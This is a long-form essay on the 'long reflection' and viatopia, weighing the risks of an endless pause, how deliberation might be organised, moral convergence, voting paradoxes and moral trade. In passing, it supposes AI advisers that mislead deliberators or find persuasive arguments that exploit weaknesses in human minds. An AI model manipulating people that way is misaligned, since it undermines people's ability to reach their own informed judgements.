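Hanson would prefer an unrestricted "age of em" to an eternal long reflection. In that future, as he pictures it, copies of human brains run on computers and compete for work. He thinks it would contain much that he values, probably more than the present world does. A reader in the same discussion also found the long reflection rather dystopian, but thought even an endless one would be better than AI destroying humanity, or than competition between edited brain copies that changed human values and led to enormous suffering.

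Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would rank an endless pause barely above extinction, since it gives up nearly all of the roughly 10²² reachable stars. Someone who thinks a happy, peaceful Earth has most of the value possible would think it loses very little. For people whose main concern is suffering, a gentle endless pause might be one of the best outcomes, because it would keep suffering from spreading to other stars. A cruel one could be far worse than extinction. How much risk of an endless pause to accept depends on which of these views is right, which is one of the questions the reflection is meant to answer.

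The size of the acceptable risk can be worked out for particular assumptions. Let the value of the future without any reflection be 1, and let M be its value after a completed reflection. If there is a probability e that the pause never ends, and an endless pause has value w, then pausing is better when

(1 − e) × M + e × w > 1

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of an endless pause, leaving aside every other risk.

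| Value after a completed reflection (M) | Endless pause half as good as not reflecting (w = 0.5) | Endless pause no better than extinction (w = 0) | Endless pause full of suffering (w = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 45% |

If reflection would make the future ten times as good, people could accept a large risk that the pause would never end, even if a permanent pause were as bad as extinction. But the acceptable risk would fall below 1% if reflection would improve the future by only a tenth and the guardians might be cruel.

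A lasting tyranny could also arise without a pause. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that AI will make extensive control over the future possible this century, and that somebody will then try to take that control. The risk of tyranny therefore counts against the pause only to the extent that the pause's guardians would be more likely to entrench themselves, or would rule more cruelly, than whoever would gain power without a pause.

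## Who would deliberate, and how

The pause is worth its risks only if people learn enough during it to choose a better future. That depends on who deliberates, what help they have, and how they turn their conclusions into a decision. MacAskill and Ord have described the deliberation in three ways, none detailed enough to serve as a plan for an institution.

### Three designs

| Design | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
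|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2018 | About 10 billion people, with arguments from AI | Debate what is of value and judge the arguments | One moral view, or confidence spread over several |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Many cultures with different values | Argue, experiment and move between societies | Better ways of life spread, with no final verdict |
| Ord | Philosophy, politics, religion, civil society and science | Carry on much as they have for 3,000 years | Enough understanding to choose a future |

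Nobody could follow the whole debate that MacAskill imagined in the 2018 interviews collected by MichaelA. If 10 billion people each wrote one page, reading them all at 100 pages a day would take about 270,000 years. People would therefore rely on AI to select and summarise arguments as well as produce them. Humans would still make the final judgement, but the AI's designers would influence the arguments they saw.

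Gloor describes how this could go wrong in a comment on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 forum post by Larks. An AI assistant meant to be neutral still has to choose its words, and people who hear the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions. An assistant that searched for widely persuasive arguments might also find some that work only because they exploit a weakness in human minds. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it, and feel as if they had been convinced of a new morality. People could partly protect themselves by consulting assistants from rival developers and checking whether the order of the arguments changed their conclusions.

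MacAskill's 2022 design is a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try different ways of living and the better ones gradually win out. It does not need a single worldwide debate. A review that shares the title of his book, *What We Owe The Future*, explains that he compares moral views to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. He wants people to explore before their views set. *Reason* reports that he likens the idea to John Stuart Mill's argument that free expression lets the best ideas win.

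Larks doubts that migration would reliably show which societies are better. One society might raise many children while another, slightly happier, raises none and fills up with migrants from the first. The childless society would look better judged by migration, although it would die out without the other. Migration would also stop showing how many people wanted to live in a popular country if that country had to close its borders to keep its population below an international limit. And migrants mostly choose what is good for themselves, so a society could attract them with cheap meat from badly treated animals, which could not leave.

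Larks also thinks that war and commerce have helped to keep people's beliefs realistic, because armies and firms that misunderstand the world tend to lose. Without such pressure, an idea might spread because it is enjoyable to believe or because believers punish those who reject it. Discouraging lies would not prevent this, because scholars who never lie can still repeat an analysis until it gives the result they expect, or avoid research that would make them unpopular. The worry is weaker on Ord's reading of the pause, which leaves commerce largely alone. War is also a poor test of moral ideas, since the stronger side tends to win even if its moral ideas are worse.

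The 2022 design includes little political detail. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, published on Crooked Timber, Schliesser complains that MacAskill's "political experimentalism" amounts mostly to cultural and intellectual diversity. He finds that MacAskill mentions only one political experiment with approval, China's charter cities.

### Why Ord avoids a formal structure

In the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says there are probably better ways to make moral progress than the present "messy laissez faire approach", but worries that formalising the process could make people more likely to get stuck in a trap.

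A formal process needs rules about who may speak, what counts as a good argument, and when a question is closed. A mistake in those rules could distort every later conclusion, including any about whether to change the rules. If scholars in medieval Europe had founded a permanent council on morality, most of its members would probably have been churchmen, and they might have excluded anyone who doubted the Church. An informal process has no single set of rules to get wrong, so anyone ignored by one institution can try another.

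People in an informal process may never agree on what question they are trying to answer. A philosopher could spend a career asking whether pleasure is the only good while a parliament debated who owns the asteroids, and neither would have to consider the other's work. Nobody would keep an authoritative record of what they had settled. There would also be no set moment for making a decision. That mattered less for much past moral progress, because one country could abolish slavery before its neighbours did, but the first country to settle space might decide for everyone.

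The lack of structure also fits awkwardly with Ord's stated ultimate aim. In a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the long reflection, he writes that the aim is "a final answer" to which kind of future is best. This may be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they still couldn't converge, the aim would be to reconcile the remaining views as well as possible. Somebody would have to decide when to stop seeking agreement and start negotiating, but nobody has that role in an informal process.

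People could keep the inquiry informal and set up a formal procedure only for irreversible decisions. There are precedents for designing such a procedure. In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) recommends studying how the United States Constitution, the United Nations and several major treaties came about, and how long each took. The convention that drafted the Constitution met behind closed doors in 1787 and finished in about four months. It gave the states a written proposal and a clear way to accept or reject it. But the proposal barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no enslaved person had a seat at the convention.

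### Who takes part

*The Precipice* says that "we" will reflect on what we truly desire, and *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" includes. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people took no part. Similarly, a small group could easily do most of the reflecting and then act for everyone. The people most likely to take part are those who enjoy long arguments, and after centuries of debate they might decide that anyone who still disagreed hadn't thought hard enough.

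Who chooses to take part could change the result even if every argument were fair. Suppose that 10% of people take part, and that 70% of them think humanity should settle the galaxy, compared with 30% of everyone else. A large majority of participants would be in favour, although only 34% of the whole population agreed.

Choosing participants by lot would help. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually match the whole population to within about three percentage points, and organisers could pay them to attend. But a lottery can't remove the advantage that debate gives people who argue well. Some cultures give more authority to scripture, elders or direct experience than to argument, and their members might lose every exchange without having been shown to be wrong. *Reading List Preview* suggests that nobody can fairly reject another culture's outlook without talking to its members and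 seeing things as they do. It even suggests that people might have to revive extinct cultures or create new ones, which would be a huge undertaking and would mean creating people partly to find out what they believed.

People born during the reflection could join it, but earlier generations would still influence them through schools, laws and the choice of which records to keep. Anyone born after the final decision would have to rely on others to speak for them. Long deliberation helps include future people only if each generation can reopen what the last one decided.

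Animals can't debate, but their behaviour gives some evidence about what they want. For example, researchers have let hens choose between different kinds of cage and floor. Human representatives could present such evidence, but how much weight to give it would remain a moral question. Farms raise tens of billions of animals a year, so the animals' representatives would easily outvote humanity if each animal counted as much as a person. If animals counted for nothing, their interests would matter only as much as the human participants wanted them to.

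Digital minds, if any are conscious, would be easier to consult but harder to count, because someone who could copy a mind a million times could create a million supporters. Excluding digital minds would prevent this, but it might silence most of the beings affected by the decision. A partial answer is to let anyone speak, including minds whose moral status is uncertain, but postpone deciding whether those minds can vote until people understand them better. People would still need some rule for voting in the meantime.

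The conditions under which people deliberate could also shape their values. Gloor points out that many people become dedicated altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world. In a safe and comfortable world, fewer people might build their lives around a moral cause. He doesn't say whether this would be good or bad. People in such a world might think more calmly than people do now, or they might underestimate forms of suffering that nobody around them had experienced.

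### Viatopia

MacAskill no longer treats a long period of deliberation as the only good way to prepare for the future. In *Viatopia*, an essay Forethought published in January 2026, he describes viatopia, a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody in it can say what that future will be. He compares this to lost travellers, who may not know where they should end up but can still tell that they should climb to higher ground. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, and there could be others.

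A note to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5. A society with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would therefore qualify, while one certain to reach a future worth 0.4 would not.

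A society can therefore count as a viatopia even if its existential risk is far too high for Ord's first stage. MacAskill includes very low catastrophic risk among the conditions he proposes, but his formal definition does not require it. He adds that some moral views may need a different definition. For a view that ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, a viatopia could be a society very likely to reach a near-best future and very unlikely to reach an astronomically bad one.

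The conditions fall into two groups. The first consists of "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future it wanted. MacAskill adapts this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called things such as health and freedom of thought primary goods because people want them whatever their other goals. The second group helps a society steer towards good futures. MacAskill says the list is provisional.

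| Useful whatever the aim | Useful for steering well |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Keeping many futures possible |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Helping people reflect on their values, and want to |
| Coordination to avoid war and other harmful competition | Organising debate so that better arguments win over time |
| The ability to gain from trade | Making decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value |
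| Very low catastrophic risk | Making these arrangements hard to overturn |

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopian planners choose an ideal society and try to build it. He thinks they have a bad record, because many of the utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian today. Piecemeal reformers reject such grand plans and deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach protopianism. MacAskill compares these reformers to a climber who only goes uphill, and so may never cross a valley to reach a higher mountain.

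He thinks piecemeal reform would not be enough during the arrival of superintelligence, because people would face many huge problems at once and need a way to prioritize them. They might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure disease and slowing it down to become wiser and safer. But his list does not settle that choice either, because it includes both abundance and low risk. It also includes arrangements that keep the future open and are themselves hard to overturn, which brings back the lock-in paradox. For now, viatopia is more useful for checking whether a plan has left something out than for choosing between plans.

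MacAskill wrote the essay for a world after superintelligence, whereas Ord would have people reflect before anyone builds it. A viatopia also doesn't have to involve shared deliberation. MacAskill says Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" could count as one. In it, many communities pursue their own ideals, people can leave at any time, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. Such a world might last forever without reaching a shared answer.

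A reader of the newsletter suggested going further and aiming for "a Viatopia 'all the way down'", a society that treats no answer as final. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, likewise doubts that reflection has to be a distinct phase, as it could continue into the deep future as people face new and perhaps local questions. That works well only for choices people can reverse.

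### Deep reflection

In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog uses the newer name "deep reflection" for a process that AI would compress into a few years. In a note to the viatopia essay, MacAskill likewise suggests that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take much calendar time, so he thinks it unwise to define the reflection as very long.

How much AI could shorten the long reflection depends on what human work it would replace. Suppose a million copies of an AI system each think ten times as fast as a person. In one year they would do 10 million person-years of thinking, as much as 10,000 human philosophers would do in 1,000 years. But in MacAskill's 2018 picture, 10 billion people debate for 10,000 years, which is 100 trillion person-years, and the same AI systems would need 10 million years to match it. Much of that human debate would be repetition,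 so AI might not need to match it to find the best arguments. AI could not replace the debate if part of the purpose was for 10 billion people to make up their own minds.

In 2025, MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects AI to speed up armchair subjects, such as mathematics and computer science, much more than subjects that need slow experiments. An ideal trial of how diet in early life affects lifespan would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers were. Human decision-making and institutions would not speed up to match the technology either. He cites Robert Kennedy's remark that if American leaders had had about one day rather than 13 to deal with the Cuban missile crisis, they would probably have taken much greater risks.

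Some of the evidence for moral philosophy comes slowly. People who want to know whether a new way of raising children leads to good lives may have to wait until the children are old. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that people can do moral philosophy in a vacuum. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also worries about long chains of reasoning that nobody tests against the world. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The reader would therefore have people reflect while expanding into space, but settlers might be unable to undo the mistakes they learned from.

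The same reader doubts that the AI systems now being built could do genuinely creative thinking. Bentham's Bulldog points to how much AI has improved since 2023 and asks what another decade of such progress would bring. That is a fair reply to a doubt based on what current systems can do. It is less clear how anyone would check the results. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but philosophers have no agreed test for a moral argument, so humans could take far longer to assess an AI's conclusion than the AI took to produce it.

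A shorter reflection would make the pause much easier to defend. For a ten-year pause to have a 90% chance of lasting, the risk of somebody breaking it could be at most about 1 in 95 each year. For a 10,000-year pause, the limit would be about 1 in 95,000. A single 20-year treaty could cover all ten years, and most people alive at the start would live to see the end. At the present death rate, about 620 million people would still die during those ten years, a tenth of the toll over a century.

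These advantages apply mainly to a pause on space settlement and other choices that would come after powerful AI. Ord's reflection would have to happen without superintelligence. Less powerful AI tools might still shorten it, but nobody knows by how much. A very short reflection would leave people less time to notice if their AI advisers were misleading them. If one company controlled the advisers, it could announce that the reflection was complete before anyone outside the company had understood the argument.

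### From a result to a decision

Even if the reflection reached a clear result, people would need a rule for adopting it, and the same opinions could lead to very different futures under different rules.

Requiring everyone to agree would protect minorities, but it would also favour whichever outcome was the default when people disagreed. If settling space required unanimous consent, a few opponents could keep the galaxy empty, but if stopping settlement required it, a few supporters could settle the whole galaxy.

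A majority could decide faster, but a bare majority would then control nearly everything for everyone who came later. It might also have no stable preference. If three groups of equal size rank three possible uses of space, for example, each use could lose to another by two to one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Machines that feel bliss | Human communities | Empty space |
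| Second group | Human communities | Empty space | Machines that feel bliss |
| Third group | Empty space | Machines that feel bliss | Human communities |

Suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether to fill space with machines, fill it with human communities, or leave it empty. Two of the groups prefer machines to human communities, two prefer human communities to empty space, and two prefer empty space to machines. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the future. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox, and more reflection removes it only if some people change their rankings.

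Dividing resources would avoid the need for a single winner. In 2018 MacAskill imagined giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He put each share at perhaps a thousand galaxies, but on the later estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, it would be two galaxies. He thought this arrangement might produce a pretty good outcome, but he wasn't sure that people could enforce the division far into the future. He also worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it.

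In an endnote that *Reading List Preview* describes, Ord considers dividing the galaxies between worldviews. If 60% of people held one view, 30% a second and 10% a third, equal shares for each person would give the smallest group a tenth of the galaxies, while equal shares for each view would give it a third. But equal shares for each view would also give people a reason to split their view into several slightly different ones, and equal shares for each mind would reward whoever created the most minds. Aldred asks whether the shares should go to people or to every being that matters morally, perhaps weighted by how much it matters. In 2024 he could find no real discussion of the question.

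Dividing galaxies between groups would also require some common rules, since someone who thinks torture is wrong will object to it even in other people's galaxies. Trade between people with different moral views might settle some of these conflicts, depending on what each side would accept in return.

The last option is to let AI decide, which MacAskill called reckless even though he has some sympathy with the view that there are moral facts to find. He was more open to transferring decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time. People could begin with reversible choices and give the AI more authority as they came to trust its judgement. But even a long record of success with reversible choices, such as how to run schools and hospitals, would be weak evidence that the AI could be trusted with an irreversible one, such as what to do with a galaxy.

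## Whether deliberation would reach an answer

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view. This depends on there being a correct view, on people finding it through good reflection, and on their acting on it. If no use of a galaxy is better than any other, no adviser, human or artificial, can earn trust over what to do with one. Even if some uses are better, people might reflect well and still miss the best one, or find it and decide they would rather do something else.

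MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask whether the world will see "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, in which most people with power reach the right moral view and are moved to act on it. They think this is "pretty unlikely" but give no figure. As an illustration, if each of the three conditions had an even chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8.

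Their post summarises *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay they wrote for Forethought. The essay assumes "reasonably good conditions", in which no early lock-in or other major obstacle prevents a good future. The long reflection is supposed to provide roughly those conditions, so their doubts apply to it too. A surprising number of people who read drafts disagreed, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. If those readers were right, it would matter much less who controlled the pause.

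### What realism and anti-realism predict

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks about them, while anti-realists think there are no moral facts independent of our attitudes. Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued over whether moral reflection resembles finding the prime factors of a very large number. A number has its factors whether or not a method finds them, so a method can fail. The second commenter replied that for an anti-realist the method's output is itself the goal, so there is no separate answer for it to miss.

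| | If realism is true | If anti-realism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct answer? | Yes, the same one for everybody | Only relative to the attitudes of a person or group |
| Would good reflection find it? | It might draw people in from very different starting points | People may find their own answers, but these need not match |
| Would people act on it? | Perhaps not, since it may be far from anything they want | More likely, since it grows out of what they want |

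Moral realists can explain why people who start with very different views might come to agree. In 2018 MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that, on his own theory, interacting with conscious experiences is critical to understanding what is right. Anyone who had the relevant experiences would then have access to the same evidence. He also raised the possibility that the truth is such a strong attractor that people would reach it even through wars and feudal societies, given enough time and reasoning power, but said he was probably not that optimistic.

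But the truth might strike most people as alien, and philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs move people to act. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it, while externalists think a person could believe this and not care. Forethought's essay describes a problem in either case. If internalists are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require sacrifices of them, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalists are right, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, like those who agree they ought to give to charity but don't.

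Anti-realists have the opposite problem. On the simplest version of anti-realism, one outcome is better than another for me if I prefer it. But people's preferences differ, and each of us cares more about our own hunger than about a stranger's, so the future could not match everyone's preferences. A subtler version uses what I would prefer if I were better informed and more consistent, and had thought for longer. People would then converge only if their different ways of improving themselves led to the same preferences. An anti-realist could say that only one way is correct, but that would bring back the kind of objective authority that anti-realists doubt.

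MacAskill has remarked that lasting disagreement would make him doubt that there are moral facts. This is good reasoning, and some invented numbers show how much the outcome should change someone's confidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that moral facts exist, and that 10,000 years of good reflection would bring agreement with a probability of 60% if they do and 10% if they don't. Disagreement should then lower their confidence in moral facts to 31%, and agreement should raise it to 86%. But people can also agree because dissent is discouraged or because they all consult the same AI. If agreement would come about half the time even without moral facts, it should raise confidence only to 55%. So if a reflection discouraged dissent, its result would be much harder to interpret.

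### Why careful people might go on disagreeing

Stocker doubts that there is a single answer for people to converge on. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that real goods can be incompatible. Stocker says that in the two thousand years of history the Classical and Christian traditions have shared, nobody has built a state on the Classical ideal without systematically violating Christian morality. Even within the Classical world, Athens offered broad citizenship and political participation, while Sparta had kings, an aristocracy and compulsory military service. If each had goods that the other had to give up, no amount of thought would produce a city with all of them. Stocker accepts that most value systems may share something like the Golden Rule, but he calls that a basic heuristic of the kind we teach to five-year-olds. People could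 agree on it and still not know how best to organise a society.

There can be a correct answer even if goods conflict. MacAskill said on Conversations with Tyler that a pluralist can believe in one true moral view that recognises several competing sources of reasons. Athens and Sparta, for example, might have been good in different ways, with neither better than the other. People could discover this through a long reflection, then stop looking for a single ideal and make room for several. That would be easy in a universe with billions of galaxies, except where a value applies to everyone, as when a Christian who thinks a Classical state is wicked objects just as much to one in another galaxy.

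What people agree on now may be a poor guide to what they would agree on later. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people who want very different things can all support them. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, while other people think a good life is one that satisfies a person's preferences. Both groups want to cure malaria. But if hedonists could design any kind of mind, they might choose one that feels undifferentiated bliss and has hardly any preferences to satisfy. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar divide between people who think a great future must have recognisably human values and people who think it must be radically different from humanity today. They agree about preventing obvious catastrophes from AI, but may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

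People also agree because disagreeing would harm them. Plural marriage was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the federal government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If agreement today depends partly on pressure like this, it might weaken in a world safe enough for people to think as they liked.

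Moral philosophers, who have spent the most time on these questions, have not converged so far. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that utilitarianism was basically the dominant view among them in the early 20th century. By 2018, he estimated, about two-thirds rejected consequentialism, the broader family of views that judge acts only by their consequences. This shift looks more like a change of fashion than steady progress toward an answer, though it is weak evidence about a long reflection because the profession is small and a century is short.

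Even people who accept the same theory may disagree about how to apply it. Two hedonists would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of experience are best, and what sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently. Forethought's essay calls such open questions "free parameters". Suppose there are ten of them, each with two plausible answers. If people answer at random, any two of them have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all ten. If realism is true, they should do better, but even if everyone had a 90% chance of getting each question right, only about 35% would get all ten right.

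How much this matters depends on whether the range of near-best futures is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. If a future that gets eight of the ten questions right is nearly as good as one that gets all ten, rough agreement would be enough. Their pessimism about convergence is therefore only as well supported as their claim that most good futures fall far short of the best.

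### Two careful routes from one starting view

Reflection may also lead the same person to different places. Imagine that Clara and an exact copy of her study population ethics separately. They begin with three beliefs, held with different degrees of confidence:

| Belief | Confidence at the start |
|---|---|
| Adding happy lives never makes the world worse, if it harms nobody | 70% |
| For the same people, a larger total of welfare, shared equally, is better | 85% |
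| A trillion barely good lives are worse than 10 billion excellent ones | 75% |

The three beliefs conflict, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed with a similar case. Suppose a world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and then gains 990 billion people with a welfare of 0.5 each. The first belief implies that the world is no worse. If everyone's welfare then becomes 1, the total rises from 995 billion to 1,000 billion and is shared equally, so the second belief implies that the world is better. But the world now contains a trillion barely good lives, and the third belief implies that this is worse than the original world.

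Both Claras follow the sensible rule of giving up the least firmly held belief when beliefs conflict. Clara first reads a novel that portrays barely good lives so vividly that her confidence in the third belief rises to 85%. She then discovers the conflict and gives up the first belief. An essay on the value of existence later fails to move her because it appeals to the belief she has rejected. Her copy reads the essay first, and her confidence in the first belief rises to 80%. When she discovers the conflict, she gives up the third belief. The novel upsets her when she reads it later, but she puts this down to a feeling she has learned to distrust. Clara ends up wanting a small, flourishing population, while her copy wants an enormous one.

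Each person settled a question too soon, though neither made an error of fact or logic. If they had read both books before deciding, both would have been 80% confident in the first belief and 85% confident in each of the other two, and both would have given up the first. A reasoner who gives every piece of evidence a fixed weight reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. A long reflection could encourage people to reason this way by making them revisit what they had rejected.

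It is harder to say how much weight the novel deserves. If it should have raised Clara's confidence by only two points, she and her copy would both have given up the third belief after reading both books. A realist can say that the right weight depends on how reliably such novels lead readers to the truth. An anti-realist can appeal only to the reader's own standards, which her reading may also change. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked whether a person trying to solve ethics should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whichever came first would affect how they understood the rest.

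MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. A commenter on their post modelled reflection as a random walk, in which the distance between two people grows on average with the square root of time, so they would be ten times as far apart after 10,000 years as after 100.

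This model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Without any pull, a walker who takes 10,000 random steps, each one metre long, will typically end up about 100 metres from the start. If each step also takes the walker 1% of the way towards a fixed point, they will typically stay within about seven metres of that point, however long they walk. So even a weak pull could overcome a great deal of drift, but it would have to be towards the truth, and some false ideas also attract believers strongly.

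People might not accept where their own reflection leads. Forethought's essay suggests that many would see their idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature", an idea the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed at more length. A version of me that had taken in all the relevant information would need a mind far larger than a human one, and might want things I could not understand. I might defer to this being because it knows more than I do, or reject it because it is no longer me in any sense I care about.

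I may trust several methods of reflection that give different results, so asking which one I trust does not help much. Asking which method I would trust after reflecting is circular, since a brainwashed person also approves of the process that changed their mind. On this view, reflection has to end in a choice about what kind of person to be. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* was content with this, and described reflection as a way of "making, and discovering, myself". But two people could then make different choices without either being mistaken.

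Others may never want to reflect so openly. Even if you suspected that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Wealth may not make people much more interested in the good of the world either. Forethought's essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

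### Trade in place of agreement

People who cannot agree may still be able to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think bargaining is the most likely way for humanity to get close to the best possible future. Only some people would need to find the right view and care about it, provided they could trade with everyone else.

Ord wrote about moral trade in 2015. In a simple case, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Groups could make similar trades over galaxies. If environmentalists wanted above all to preserve the Earth, and utilitarians wanted to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives, the utilitarians could leave the Earth alone in return for almost everything else.

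How much two groups can gain depends on whether their aims are compatible. The following illustrative figures show how much of its ideal each group achieves if each starts with half of the reachable galaxies.

| Aims of the two groups | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| The first needs one galaxy; the second wants as many as possible | 100% and 50% | Almost 100% each |
| Both want as many as possible, and one kind of life serves both fairly well | 50% each | 80% each |
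| Both want as many as possible, for incompatible uses | 50% each | 50% each |

The middle row could describe hedonists and people who value wisdom, if they created beings that were both blissful and wise. The last row is the difficult case, because two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have nothing to offer each other, even though they have much in common.

Forethought's essay warns that such cases may become more common. People who have become very rich will have satisfied the desires that require only modest wealth, and may be left with ones that can never be fully satisfied, such as collecting galaxies. Long reflection, especially with help from superintelligence, could also lead more people to value the universe in proportion to its resources. Deliberation meant to bring people together might therefore make it harder for them to compromise.

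The essay's rough guess is that if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists might make up about 1 in 100 of those who want as many resources as possible. On that guess, if this 1% hold the correct moral view, if that view always calls for more resources, and if trade adds little, they would achieve only a small fraction of what they hoped for.

Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so others could extort most of their resources without hurting anyone.

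If people carry out even a few threats, the loss could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm done by resources spent on threats is ten times the good they would otherwise do. A future in which threats used up 9% of all resources would then be worth about nothing. If the harm were a hundred times the good, 1% would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats closely, and little public research exists, partly because publicity could encourage people to make threats. A legal system might prevent threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with different values would accept one or that it would last.

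Trade also requires someone who holds the right view and has something to trade. If 1 person in 1,000 holds it, a ruling council of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including one, while an assembly of 10,000 chosen the same way would almost certainly include one. A majority can also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best things a person can buy.

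These arguments have made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, leaving suffering risks aside. That figure is an average over good and bad cases, not the probability that people will agree.

### Thinking without acting

Larks argues that a long halt to physical progress would make people worse at moral thinking as well as poorer. Engineers and traders have to follow arguments to their conclusions and give up ideas that fail, and Larks thinks these habits carry over into moral philosophy. A society that depends on such people also respects clear thinking more. Without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share, deciding on the conclusion first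 and looking for reasons afterwards. Larks therefore thinks people should reflect while they expand through space.

Larks admits to criticising a harsh version of the plan, and Ord's pause would let most science and commerce continue. But growth could not stay fast for 10,000 years. At 0.1% a year, the economy would grow by only about 8% over an eighty-year life. That might feel much like no growth, so the politics Larks fears could return.

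Larks's examples are less convincing. Larks thinks ideas held with little concern for truth have become much more entrenched in universities than in businesses, because firms have to make a profit. But tobacco companies made large profits for decades while denying that cigarettes caused cancer. And mathematicians have made steady progress with little help from the market, because they can check one another's proofs. Inquiry needs some way to detect mistakes, and commerce is only one of several.

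Stocker makes a related argument about where philosophy comes from. Thucydides wanted his history of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta to be a possession for all time, but Stocker argues that Thucydides could not have written it without living in that place, under those pressures. Living in a slave society helped make Aristotle wrong about slavery. If circumstances can cause a great work's faults, they may also cause its strengths, and philosophers sheltered from events might have neither.

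People in a long reflection would not be that sheltered. They would still fall in love, raise children, make political mistakes and grow old. They would probably see less war and disaster than Thucydides did, but they could learn from his account without living through the same events, as readers have for 2,400 years. Stocker's argument is stronger against a reflection that a computer completes in a few days.

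Experience also shows people what they want. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* described a high-school student who decides to become a doctor because it would make her parents proud. After more than ten years of training, she discovers in her first month on the job that she hates it. Someone equally sure that happiness is all that matters might turn the whole universe into blissful matter, leaving nobody to notice the mistake. The commenter compared moral judgements about unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. Both this comparison and the worry about long chains of untested reasoning suggest checking theory against experience as often as possible.

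John Stuart Mill proposed a way to do this in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people should be free to try "experiments in living" as long as they do not harm others, because the worth of different ways of life has to be shown in practice. Mill and Larks both want to test ideas against reality, but Mill's test is whether the people who live by an idea find that their lives go well, rather than whether they win, as in war and commerce. His experiments are mostly small, voluntary and reversible, so the pause could allow almost all of them. A community could try a new way of life for three generations, or about 90 years, and a 10,000-year reflection would have room for more than a hundred such trials in a row and thousands more at the same time.

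Such trials can show whether people flourish without private property, or whether they regret living for 300 years. They cannot show whether a universe with twice as many happy people would be better, because nobody can consult people who never exist. They also may not show whether a machine that claims to suffer really does. Settling the solar system would teach people a lot about life in space, but little about what happens to a society that nobody can ever call back. People will have to rely on argument for questions like these whether or not they pause, and expanding first would make some mistakes permanent.

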